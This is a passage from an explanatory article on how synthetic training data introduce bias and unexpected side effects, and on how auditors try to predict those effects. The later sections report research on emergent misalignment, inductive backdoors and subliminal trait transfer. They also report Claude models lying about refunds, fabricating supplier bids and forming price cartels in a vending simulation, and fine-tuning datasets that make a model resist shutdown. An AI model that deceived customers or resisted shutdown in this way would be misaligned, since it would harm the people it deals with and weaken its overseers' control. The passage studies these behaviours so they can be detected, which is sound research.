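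Statistical software also contains assumptions. Lee and colleagues examine the Synthetic Data Vault, an open-source package that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The original 2016 version offered four distributions for modelling a column of numbers, but by default limited the choice to two: a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, and a bell curve with its ends cut off.

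This matters for data with many extreme values, such as waiting times. If the times follow an exponential distribution, about one in 150 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean. In a bell curve, only about one in 32,000 does, and a bell curve cut off at that point produces none. The package offered the exponential distribution as one of its four shapes, but a user had to know to select it.

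### Filters discard some kinds of example more than others

Developers often generate more data than they need and filter it to keep the best. The filter may be a simple rule, a comparison with real examples, or an AI judge (a language model that scores each item). Suppose a judge accepts 90% of dialogues in standard English but 60% of those in a regional dialect. If 5% of the dialogues were in dialect before filtering, about 3.4% are afterwards. The judge accepts 88.5% of the dialogues overall, so a developer who checks only that rate is unlikely to notice the difference.

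Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, tested filters that compare synthetic images with a real reference set. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then repeatedly generated images, filtered them and retrained the generator. In one test, the reference set contained only aeroplanes, and the filter kept the images closest to that set's average. The variety of the training images fell rapidly.

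A reference set containing only aeroplanes is an extreme case, so the researchers also divided the photographs unevenly among ten parties, as might happen with hospitals that cannot pool their records. After ten rounds, they measured how much of the variety in real images the synthetic images covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random selection scored 0.48. Three existing filters scored 0.47, 0.40 and 0.35, so filtering was no better than random selection and sometimes much worse.

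The same filters slowed the decline when each party had a representative reference set. They also worked better than random selection on pictures of celebrities' faces, even with uneven reference sets, perhaps because all faces share a basic structure. A narrow reference set therefore does the most harm when real cases vary widely. For example, a hospital that treats only adults might filter synthetic patients against its own records and discard the children as errors.

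Text filters can have the same effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on how synthetic training data affects communities whose languages have little text online, warns that cleaning a dataset may remove authentic but rare language, including slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

### Privacy noise falls hardest on small groups

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect published data. Developers usually meet it by adding random noise to the statistics that a generator learns from. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

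The noise needed to protect a simple count doesn't depend on how large the count is. At ε = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which is an error of 0.14% for a group of 10,000 people but 14% for a group of 100.

Andrey and colleagues looked for this effect in almost 490,000 real records from the American Community Survey, covering white and Black people in five states. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. The researchers generated synthetic records and compared every pair of attributes, such as age and occupation, with the real data. They measured error as the share of synthetic records that would have to change to make a pair match, averaged over all pairs.

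With AIM, one of the best generators tested, and a separate model for each group, stronger privacy clearly harmed the smaller groups more. Lowering ε from 100 to 1, which strengthens privacy, raised the error from 1.4% to 2.6% for white men and from 2.9% to 8.1% for Black men.

The usual approach is to fit one model to everyone. With this approach, AIM's error at ε = 1 was 2.9% for white men and 8.6% for Black men. In a version without noise, which the researchers adapted themselves, the errors were 3.2% and 12.0%. Giving up privacy protection would not have made the errors equal, because most of the disparity came from fitting a single model to a mostly white population.

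### Corrections can create new distortions

Suppose a company has the records of 900 male and 100 female engineers. Of the men, 30% are under 30, compared with 80% of the women, because the company has only recently begun to hire women. To balance the dataset, a developer generates 800 more women who resemble the existing ones. Men and women are now equal in number, but the share of engineers under 30 has risen from 35% to 55%. A model trained on the result may learn that engineers are young. *AI Insights* (2025), a British government guide, warns about this kind of side effect and recommends continuous checks against fairness measures and validation on independent data.

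Another correction is to fit a separate model to each group, which forces the generator to learn the smaller groups' own patterns. In the census experiment by Andrey and colleagues, this usually made the synthetic records much more accurate. The researchers also trained classifiers on the synthetic records to predict whether a person had a high or low income, and tested them on real people's records. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. The table gives the results without privacy noise for AIM and for MST, a simpler generator. "Loss" is how many percentage points lower the classifier scored than one trained on real data.

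| Generator and group | Error, one model | Error, separate models | Loss, one model | Loss, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, white men | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AIM, Black men | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| MST, white men | 7.6 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| MST, Black men | 16.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 16.2 |

With MST, the correction more than halved the error in the records of Black men but doubled the classifier's loss for them. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate models missed information that the classifier needed and the single model had captured. A developer who checked only how closely the synthetic records matched the real ones would have counted the change as a success.

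Restoring missing categories doesn't restore the relationships between them. Lee and colleagues found ways to keep the rare cases in their synthetic census, but implausible combinations also appeared. The real data contained one person recorded as both female and a husband, while a synthetic version contained 259. Another 333 synthetic people were both married and single. The synthetic version also lacked the widowed women in tech support who appeared in the real data.

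### Training on generated data repeats the errors

In 2023 and 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. In the simplest version, each model is a bell curve. The first curve is fitted to n real values, and each later curve is fitted only to n new values drawn from the one before it.

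Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the variance still tends to shrink over time. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original. These small losses accumulate, and the variance eventually goes to zero. With 100 values per round, it typically falls to about 36% of its original level after 100 rounds.

Rare categories can vanish much sooner. If 1% of cases belong to a category and each round uses 100 records, the first synthetic dataset has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A generator trained only on that dataset cannot bring the category back.

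In 2024, Wyllie and colleagues described "fairness feedback loops," in which repeated training on synthetic data can produce unfair results even if the original data were unbiased. If one model's output slightly under-represents a group, the next model has fewer examples of that group to learn from.

Later work made the general prospect look less alarming. The most dramatic failures often come from experiments in which each round's synthetic data replace everything before them, which *Position* regards as unrealistic. Developers can instead add new synthetic data to the existing pool and keep the real data. Qiao and colleagues restate a proof by Kazdan and colleagues that, for the bell curve, the variance then settles on average at this fraction of its original value:

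sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 values per round, that is 98.4%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that generative models in general inevitably collapse if they train only on synthetic data, but that keeping enough real data in the mix can prevent or slow the collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes adding real data as the standard remedy.

But keeping real data doesn't solve the problem for everyone. Qiao and colleagues proved that if a filter keeps favouring examples near a single target, the variance goes to zero even when all the old data stay in the pool. When Li and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning over several rounds, the bias grew and eventually worsened the results for majority groups too. *Position* predicts that the greatest remaining danger will be for minority languages and dialects, which have few real examples to keep.

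Researchers also use "model collapse" to mean different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including any rise in a model's average error compared with training on real data, a steady worsening over successive rounds, and the loss of rare cases alone. A developer can therefore read that mixing in real data prevents collapse, see a stable average error, and still have a model that handles rare cases worse each year.

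### Reducing bias or only appearing to

Many people recommend synthetic data as a cure for bias. Offenhuber (2025) notes the claim that unrealistic training data can improve models by compensating for known biases. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, propose generating extra examples where real data are sparse, such as financial transactions in rural areas, but they don't test the idea.

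Whitney and Norman warn that this can turn into "diversity-washing", in which a dataset appears to answer justified criticism of whom it represents, but only superficially. Their examples are the faces from Synthesis AI and Microsoft. In their view, this false confidence also helps legitimise technologies such as facial recognition that may continue to harm under-represented groups.

Both sides can be right because they have different situations in mind. Synthetic data are most likely to reduce a bias when developers know what is missing and have either varied real examples of it or reliable rules for producing it. The cyclist company could probably reduce its bias this way once it discovered the gap caused by its timetable, because it already has images of many different cyclists in daylight and can simulate dusk well. It would still need to test the retrained detector on real cyclists at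 dusk, since people may dress or ride differently then.

Developers are open to the charge of diversity-washing when they have little information about a group and treat a large number of generated examples as a substitute for it, or when they balance the attributes they have listed and assume the rest will be balanced too. Lee and colleagues could restore the missing countries because they were already worried about rare cases and looked for them. A bias that nobody has identified goes uncorrected, and it may get worse when developers generate more data to fix a different one.

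A developer could still use FaceSynthetics to test whether a hat or a change of expression confuses a face detector, but would need photographs of far more than 30 Black men to measure how well the detector works for them.

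## Why do developers not know which biases to look for?

Developers can usually test for a bias they suspect, but it is harder to work out which biases to suspect. Most developers look for faults by reading samples of their data, which reveals only faults they can recognise in single examples. Testing every subgroup would require billions of tests. Some training data also change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody would guess from their content.

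### Most developers check synthetic data by eye

Kapania and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 organisations in the United States between May and August 2024. Nineteen were practitioners who build generative AI, mostly with text, and ten were responsible AI specialists. The practitioners' most common way of checking synthetic data was to look at some of it, which they called "eyeballing" or "spot-checking". One scrolled through each new dataset to see whether it made sense and followed the instructions. Another looked at examples every few weeks. The practitioners acknowledged that it was hard to stay consistent when different team members checked the data.

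Few practitioners did much else. Some ran small studies with experts such as doctors, or trained a model on a little synthetic data to see how its performance changed. One team kept the items in which the generator had the highest confidence, and the practitioner who described this said the logic was circular.

Eyeballing a dataset catches some faults. One practitioner wanted a generator to produce responses reflecting various stereotypes for a safety test, and found that "all the responses were about tacos". A single example that mentioned Mexican food was getting into the prompts and overriding everything else. That fault was easy to see because it appeared in every response. A reader who looks at 200 items has an 87% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it appears in 1% of items, but only an 18% chance if it appears in 0.1%.

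Omissions are harder to spot because no single item shows them. Cyclists at dusk should appear in about 2% of street scenes, so a sample of 200 is large enough to reveal the gap in the company's simulated data. But reviewers will notice the gap only if they are counting cyclists at dusk, because each scene looks fine on its own.

The practitioners also described things they didn't know how to check. One who worked on medical images needed a doctor's help to judge whether they were realistic, since the signs of some conditions are subtle. A team working on product safety had no real user data to show how varied its test cases should be. Another practitioner measured diversity by counting how many of a thousand generated examples were redundant. By that measure, ten million different scenes of daytime cyclists would count as highly diverse, even though none showed a cyclist at night. One practitioner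 could find no clear indicator of whether the generator was portraying under-represented groups accurately.

Deadlines made the problem worse. Practitioners described companies that prioritized generating more data over checking it, and one recalled several failed attempts to improve the documentation of synthetic data. Some teams also used the same or similar models to generate training data, write tests and score the answers, so a bias shared by these models could go unnoticed at every stage.

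The sample was small and entirely American, and the interviews are now more than two years old. At least one large developer has since gone well beyond eyeballing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, helped to summarise the transcripts and rate how surprising or concerning each one was, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. A team can examine far more this way, but the review still depends on a model to recognise what is surprising, and that model may have the same blind spots as the one under review.

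Some developers don't look because they believe there is nothing to find. In the early 2020s, the computer-vision company Cvedia announced that its synthetic data were free of bias because it had used no real data. VentureBeat reported that 50 artists had built 3D models of real objects, which software turned into labelled images. The chief executive, Arjan Wijnveen, described the data as "simply created out of thin air", though he admitted that the company had used real photographs and hand labelling in some cases.

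Two AI researchers, Mike Cook and Os Keyes, replied that somebody still had to choose which objects to model. Cook imagined a military targeting system whose artists had to model mosques as possible targets and American bases as civilian buildings. Nobody would call that system unbiased just because its images were computer-generated. Keyes compared the 50 artists to 50 photographers, who would be equally limited by what they could see and imagine.

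Wijnveen responded by distinguishing "academic" biases from those that matter in a commercial product. Cvedia's public evidence was a single set of accuracy figures from FLIR Systems, a defence supplier that also funded the company. Cook and Keyes couldn't point to a specific bias, since Cvedia released no data or test results. They could only show that its reason for ruling out bias was a bad one. (Both thought the underlying technique might be useful.)

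### There are too many subgroups to test

Suppose a dataset records d yes-or-no attributes for every item. A developer defines a subgroup by choosing to require, exclude, or ignore each attribute. That makes 3^d definitions. One ignores every attribute and so describes the whole dataset, which leaves 3^d − 1 subgroups.

With two attributes, such as "cyclist" and "dusk", there are 8 subgroups. With 20 attributes, there are 3,486,784,400, and testing one per second would take about 110 years. If each of the 20 attributes had five possible values instead of two, there would be about 3.7 quadrillion subgroups.

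These totals often overstate the problem, because most of the subgroups combine a dozen or more attributes. The table breaks down the 20-attribute case for a dataset of a million items, assuming that the attributes are independent and that each is present in half of the items.

| Attributes in the definition | Number of subgroups | Items in each, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 760 | 250,000 |
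| 3 | 9,120 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 189,190,144 | 977 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 |

A computer could quickly check the 9,920 subgroups that involve up to three attributes. Cyclists at dusk would be among them, so the company could have found its gap without suspecting a problem at dusk. But it would also have had to sort the real problems from many false alarms.

Finer combinations are much harder to check. There are 1,048,576 ways to fill in all 20 attributes, so a dataset of 100,000 items must leave more than 90% of them empty. A combination might be empty because the simulator can't produce such a case, or just by chance. To tell which, the developer would have to know how common the case is in the world, and for most of these combinations nobody knows.

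A more basic difficulty is that the attribute that matters may not be on record. Say that a cyclist detector finds 98% of ordinary cyclists but only 30% of those towing a child trailer, and that 4% of the cyclists in every recorded subgroup have a trailer. If the dataset has no label for trailers, the detection rate in each subgroup is

0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 30% = 95.3%

All 3.5 billion tests would give the same reassuring result. The celebrity photographs, which had no label for the visible area of hair, posed the same problem.

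Simulated data have an advantage here because a simulator can label everything it controls. A street simulator can record the exact position of the sun and the colour of every jacket, details that would take a long time to label by hand in real photographs. But the labels cover only what somebody built into the program. If a team never thought of child trailers, its scenes would have no trailers and its dataset would have no label for them.

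### Code with security flaws can change how a model talks about people

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside the task that the developers meant to teach. Even a complete description of the dataset might not lead them to expect these side effects.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these answers, which included telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating that humanity be eradicated.

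They had picked those eight questions for display, and the rate was about 6% on a larger set they had fixed in advance. But two comparisons make it hard to blame fine-tuning in general. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for in order to teach or learn about security. The code in the two insecure datasets was nearly the same, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have had no reason to expect different results.

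A developer could assemble such data by accident, for example by collecting answers from a generator that makes security mistakes. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where every example was insecure, because the collected answers would also include plenty of sound code.

There are also doubts about how to measure the effect. Another language model usually scores the answers, and Domingues and colleagues describe earlier findings that the reported rate changes substantially with the choice of that model, the format of the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, which may explain some bad answers. The researchers therefore compiled 3,202 test items from established benchmarks, covering eight kinds of behaviour such as deception, discrimination and abuse, and left out items from the same domain as the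 training data. They tested eight open models on these items, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets.

Twelve of the datasets had a harmless version with the same prompts but good answers. Models trained on these versions showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the effect doesn't seem to be just a product of the tests. The researchers trained each combination only once, so chance could account for some of the results. Models with very similar overall rates of bad behaviour misbehaved in different ways. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only for deception could miss that it has become abusive.

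### Researchers disagree about why this happens

According to one explanation, language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a villainous one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for this. It identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common and that were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

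In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million real web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If they are right, a side effect depends partly on text the model was trained on before the developer's dataset existed, and no inspection of that dataset would reveal it.

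Another explanation is that the model infers from the data what kind of person wrote them. Someone who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user is probably careless or malicious in other matters too, whereas someone who supplies it for a security course probably isn't. This explanation fits the comparison with requested insecure code well. It is also compatible with the first explanation, since the model might represent its guess about the author as a kind of character.

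Other explanations focus on the training process. *Follow the Gradient* summarises an argument that becoming generally harmful is a more stable solution, with lower error, than learning to be harmful only in code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training, so older behaviour resurfaces.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's persona changes. They found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. Instead, a question's similarity to the training data, measured inside the model before fine-tuning, predicted how harmful the answers would be. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations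 of model and dataset.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence for a common set of directions. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested each explanation on a different mixture of data, models and training set-ups, so the results don't settle which is right. If similarity is the main factor, developers should first look for side effects using questions similar to the training data. If a model takes on a different character, problems could appear almost anywhere, and monitoring its internal activity might work better.

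### Old bird names can move a model into the nineteenth century

Insecure code is at least recognisably bad, but Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) got a side effect from data with nothing wrong in them (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century work *The Birds of America* that have since fallen out of use. The names were real, and the researchers wrote the short requests around them. The model then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century in about 60% of its answers to questions unrelated to birds. For example, it brought up the electrical telegraph when asked about recent inventions. Training on the birds' modern names didn't have this effect.

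One way to understand the result is to compare two descriptions of whoever wrote the answers. Either the author lives in the nineteenth century, or the author is modern and uses old names only for birds. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if the author is old / probability of the data if the author is modern)

Both descriptions predict the old names equally well, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change. Ten thousand more old bird names wouldn't change them either, but a few modern answers on other subjects would, because an author from the 1830s is very unlikely to mention a smartphone. If each such answer is 20 times as likely from a modern author, two of them shift the odds by a factor of 400.

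A neural network doesn't calculate these odds, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why the effect might be weaker in practice. The experiment's dataset contained only bird names in one format, while a company's fine-tuning data would usually include plenty of obviously modern material. A developer has more reason to worry when teaching a narrow skill with thousands of similar examples and nothing else.

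### A preference can pass through lists of numbers

In the bird experiment, a thoughtful reader could at least have noticed that the names were old. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a side effect that seems impossible to predict from the text. They instructed the small model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

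The researchers repeated the experiment with a generator that had emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and under 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary generators. Language models asked to examine the lists couldn't reliably detect the hidden trait.

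The effect largely disappeared when the generator and the trained model came from different starting models. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in the generator's weights that gave it the preference, and let J be the matrix that describes how the starting model's outputs on some prompt change when its weights do. The generator's outputs on that prompt then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the copy's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether the copy is moving in the same direction as the generator did, multiply the two changes together:

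Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the copy opposite to the generator's change, whatever the prompt is about. With a different starting model, J would be a different matrix and the guarantee would not hold. The calculation covers only one step of training on the generator's exact outputs, while the copy in the experiment trained for many steps on sampled numbers.

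Researchers have explained the effect of the sampled numbers in different ways. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some words and numbers are linked inside the model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect doesn't need such links. In their experiments, it came mostly from the rare points in a list where generators with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. They also found that just rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect.

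Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to affect every synthetic dataset. The risk is greatest when developers use a model to generate training data for a copy of itself, as in the experiment where Llama wrote biographies for its own fine-tuning. The researchers could easily measure a favourite animal because they had put that trait there and knew what to ask. A developer whose model inherited an unknown trait from its generator wouldn't know what to ask.

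### Training Claude on business skills made it less honest

Researchers designed those experiments to look for side effects, but Anthropic came across one in a commercial product, Claude Opus 4.7. It had trained the model on business skills and on withstanding adversarial agents (other AI systems that try to get the better of the model). In the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports discovering that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed the training for Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not state whether the training data were synthetic.

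The company brings this up to explain results on Vending-Bench 2. In this simulation, run by the testing firm Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating with them by email, setting prices and keeping the machine stocked. The firm's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often.

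Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7. At the maximum reasoning setting, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower "High" setting, the figures were $5,787 and $7,971. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The difference at the maximum setting may also be partly due to Opus 4.8's very long reasoning, which Andon Labs suspects made it lose track of earlier events.

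Anthropic seems to have found the problem late, although it doesn't give a date. When it released Opus 4.7, it reported low rates of deception in its evaluations and better honesty than the previous model on some measures. It changed the training only with Opus 4.8, so it probably didn't connect the dishonesty to the business training until after Opus 4.7's release. The connection looks natural in hindsight, since hard bargaining often rewards bluffing. But a developer teaching a model to negotiate and spot cheats could easily test for those skills and never check whether the model lies to customers about refunds.

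Anthropic doesn't say whether the dishonesty appeared outside business settings. If it didn't, Domingues and colleagues wouldn't count it as emergent misalignment, because their definition excludes bad behaviour within the domain of the training. A side effect confined to business would also fit the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues that harm is greatest close to the training data, and could help explain why a business simulation exposed the problem when results on more general tests looked good.

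The business training probably wasn't the only cause. Two other models that Andon Labs tested, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, behaved similarly, and Anthropic attributes only part of Opus 4.7's behaviour to this training. Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of one component. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical in the simulation, Andon Labs thought its reasoning had more to do with fear of consequences than with ethics.

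Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest. Some of the behaviour soon returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks after the results for Opus 4.8, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers.

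## Can an auditor predict what a model will learn by examining its training data?

Anthropic seems to have connected Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty to its business training only after releasing the model. If an auditor could predict such side effects from the data, developers could fix a dataset before training on it. People are poor at making these predictions, and AI models are better but unreliable. Most methods also require the auditor to name a behaviour first, so they can test for a suspected bias but can't find an unknown one.

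### Experts barely beat chance

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 small synthetic fine-tuning datasets whose side effects are often hard to guess from their content. Most contain about 150 prompts with answers. Each dataset raises the rate of one of eight behaviours in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, acting distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century.

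One of the datasets gives casual advice on everyday matters, such as what to cook with a leftover chicken and how to replace cumin in taco meat. After training on it, the model told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". (The same answer went on to advise against driving for 24 hours, so the model was confused as well as reckless.)

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict side effects like this one. Each person was given nine datasets. For each dataset, they read ten examples, and the rest if they wished, then chose one of the eight behaviours. One of the nine was an attention check that showed its behaviour openly, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes for each prediction.

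The study has two sets of scores. Ye and colleagues originally planned to accept only the behaviour that each dataset was intended to cause. They later found that many datasets caused several behaviours, so a participant could name a real side effect and be marked wrong. For the second set of scores, they fine-tuned the small model twice more on each dataset, tested it for all eight behaviours, and also accepted any behaviour that appeared both times. On average, this made about four of the eight answers correct for each dataset, which raised the score for random guessing from one in eight to about one in two.

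| | Intended behaviour only | Any behaviour the dataset causes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | 67% |

The last row, calculated from the study's counts, helps to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 86%. About two-thirds of the 64 datasets make the small model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to name the intended behaviour in 82 of its 192 trials. In 64 of those trials it answered "resists shutdown", and 44 of these answers (69%) counted as correct, about the same rate as giving that answer every time. Only 12 of its other answers gained credit under the second scoring. The researchers' 70 extra correct answers were more varied, covering seven behaviours.

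Ye and colleagues suspect that resistance to shutdown is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down, which it previously answered with disclaimers. If so, naming this behaviour is little evidence of insight into any particular dataset. The scores for the intended behaviour are better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol found things in the data that people missed, even though the scoring method marks some correct answers wrong.

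Its 57% score still isn't an estimate of how well an AI auditor would do on other data. Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets using earlier predictions by three versions of GPT-5.6, taking equal numbers for which none, one, two and all three versions had named the intended behaviour. Those earlier predictions therefore had to average 50%. The score would have been higher with more easy datasets and lower with more hard ones.

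### Auditors do worse without a list of behaviours

Both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol had help that an auditor wouldn't normally have. They chose from a short list that included the right answer, and they knew that every dataset had a side effect. In an early experiment, AI auditors could also answer "none of the above", but they chose this too often, so Ye and colleagues removed it.

In a test closer to a search for an unknown bias, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and suggested up to four side effects without a list to choose from. At least one suggestion fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets, and the best suggestion partially matched it for another 37%. For the rest, the match was weak or absent.

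The suggestions contained some information about what a model would learn. In a later sample of 540 datasets, they matched behaviours that a dataset caused 19% of the time, compared with 7% for behaviours it didn't cause. A developer could use such suggestions to decide what to test after training, as long as false leads were easy to check.

Predicting what a model will learn from its training data is useful only if different models learn similar things from the same data. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. The intended behaviour increased in all five models for 72% of the datasets. Effects that auditors could predict were more likely to carry over to other models. Among datasets whose intended behaviour all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those whose intended behaviour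 none of the three had identified.

Many of the effects were weak. A dataset could enter the collection if at least three of the trained model's 75 to 96 test answers showed the behaviour and the trained model's score exceeded the untrained model's normal range. When Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on the 540 datasets, which came from a later release with a stricter threshold, only 66% passed that threshold again. An auditor can't perfectly predict what a model will learn from the data if training twice on the same data gives different results.

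They had made the threshold stricter because fine-tuning on ordinary data could pass the original one for some behaviours. Some effects in the first collection may therefore come from fine-tuning in general. The tests also covered only single questions and answers, and the datasets were tiny compared with those companies use.

### Forecasting whether a side effect will appear

An auditor usually has to work out whether a dataset has a side effect at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about this. Each question specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure significantly more common.

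The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Half of the datasets are synthetic and were written for the benchmark. Ten of these have a narrow flaw and six are harmless. The other half come from Dolci and UltraChat, two collections of largely model-written text that developers use for training, and most of these datasets have flawed examples mixed in. Chen and colleagues trained the models, then tested what they had learned with 200 multiple-choice questions on each failure mode. Every question had one bad option.

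Leading AI models did badly when asked directly for the probability that a failure would become more common. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would about 65% of the time give a higher probability to a case in which the failure became more common than to one in which it didn't. The worst would do so 48% of the time, slightly below chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 48.8% of cases on a test with equal numbers of each kind. It had done much better in the study by Ye and colleagues, but there it could rely on every dataset having a side effect.

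Chen and colleagues raised the 65% to 80% by dividing the prediction into four numbers:

- how often the failure mode had appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode
- the highest such score the dataset gets for any failure mode
- how often the untrained model already chooses the bad option

An AI model reads the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns, and another step turns the report into four scores. A logistic regression fitted to past cases then combines the scores into a probability. The researchers tested the system on datasets it hadn't seen and on models stronger than any it had learned from.

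The system was right in 69.7% of cases on the balanced test, but in the original test set the failure became more common in only about 22% of cases. At that rate, if the system is 70% accurate both when the failure becomes more common and when it doesn't, 1,000 forecasts would include 154 correct warnings and 234 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable when a warning leads to a closer look at the data, but it would be wasteful to discard a dataset after every warning.

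The auditor has to name a failure mode to use the system. But the forecasts depend almost entirely on the highest score for any failure mode, which correlates at 0.79 with the number of failures that actually appear. The system therefore mostly detects data that are bad in general, so it might also warn of a failure that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues propose testing this by leaving some failure modes out when fitting the system and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them, but they haven't done so. The approach would probably work better for insecure code, which has a recognisable flaw, than for old bird names, which have none.

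Forecasts may also help to clean a dataset. Chen and colleagues used them to help choose which examples to remove from 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. In multiple-choice tests on four models, training on the cleaned data did less harm than training on the full set. But removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked just as well. When an AI tester held longer conversations with one of the trained models, the benefit was within the margin of error.

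### Persona vectors look for a named trait

The methods described so far rely on reading the dataset. Other methods run it through the model and examine the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer. In principle, these methods can reveal patterns that no reader would notice.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025 by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, are one example. To build a vector for sycophancy, the auditor has a model answer the same questions twice, first with instructions to be sycophantic and then with instructions not to be. The auditor then subtracts the average hidden state of the second set of answers from that of the first. The result is a direction, v, that represents sycophancy inside the model.

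The auditor then compares each answer in the training data with the answer the untrained model would have given to the same prompt:

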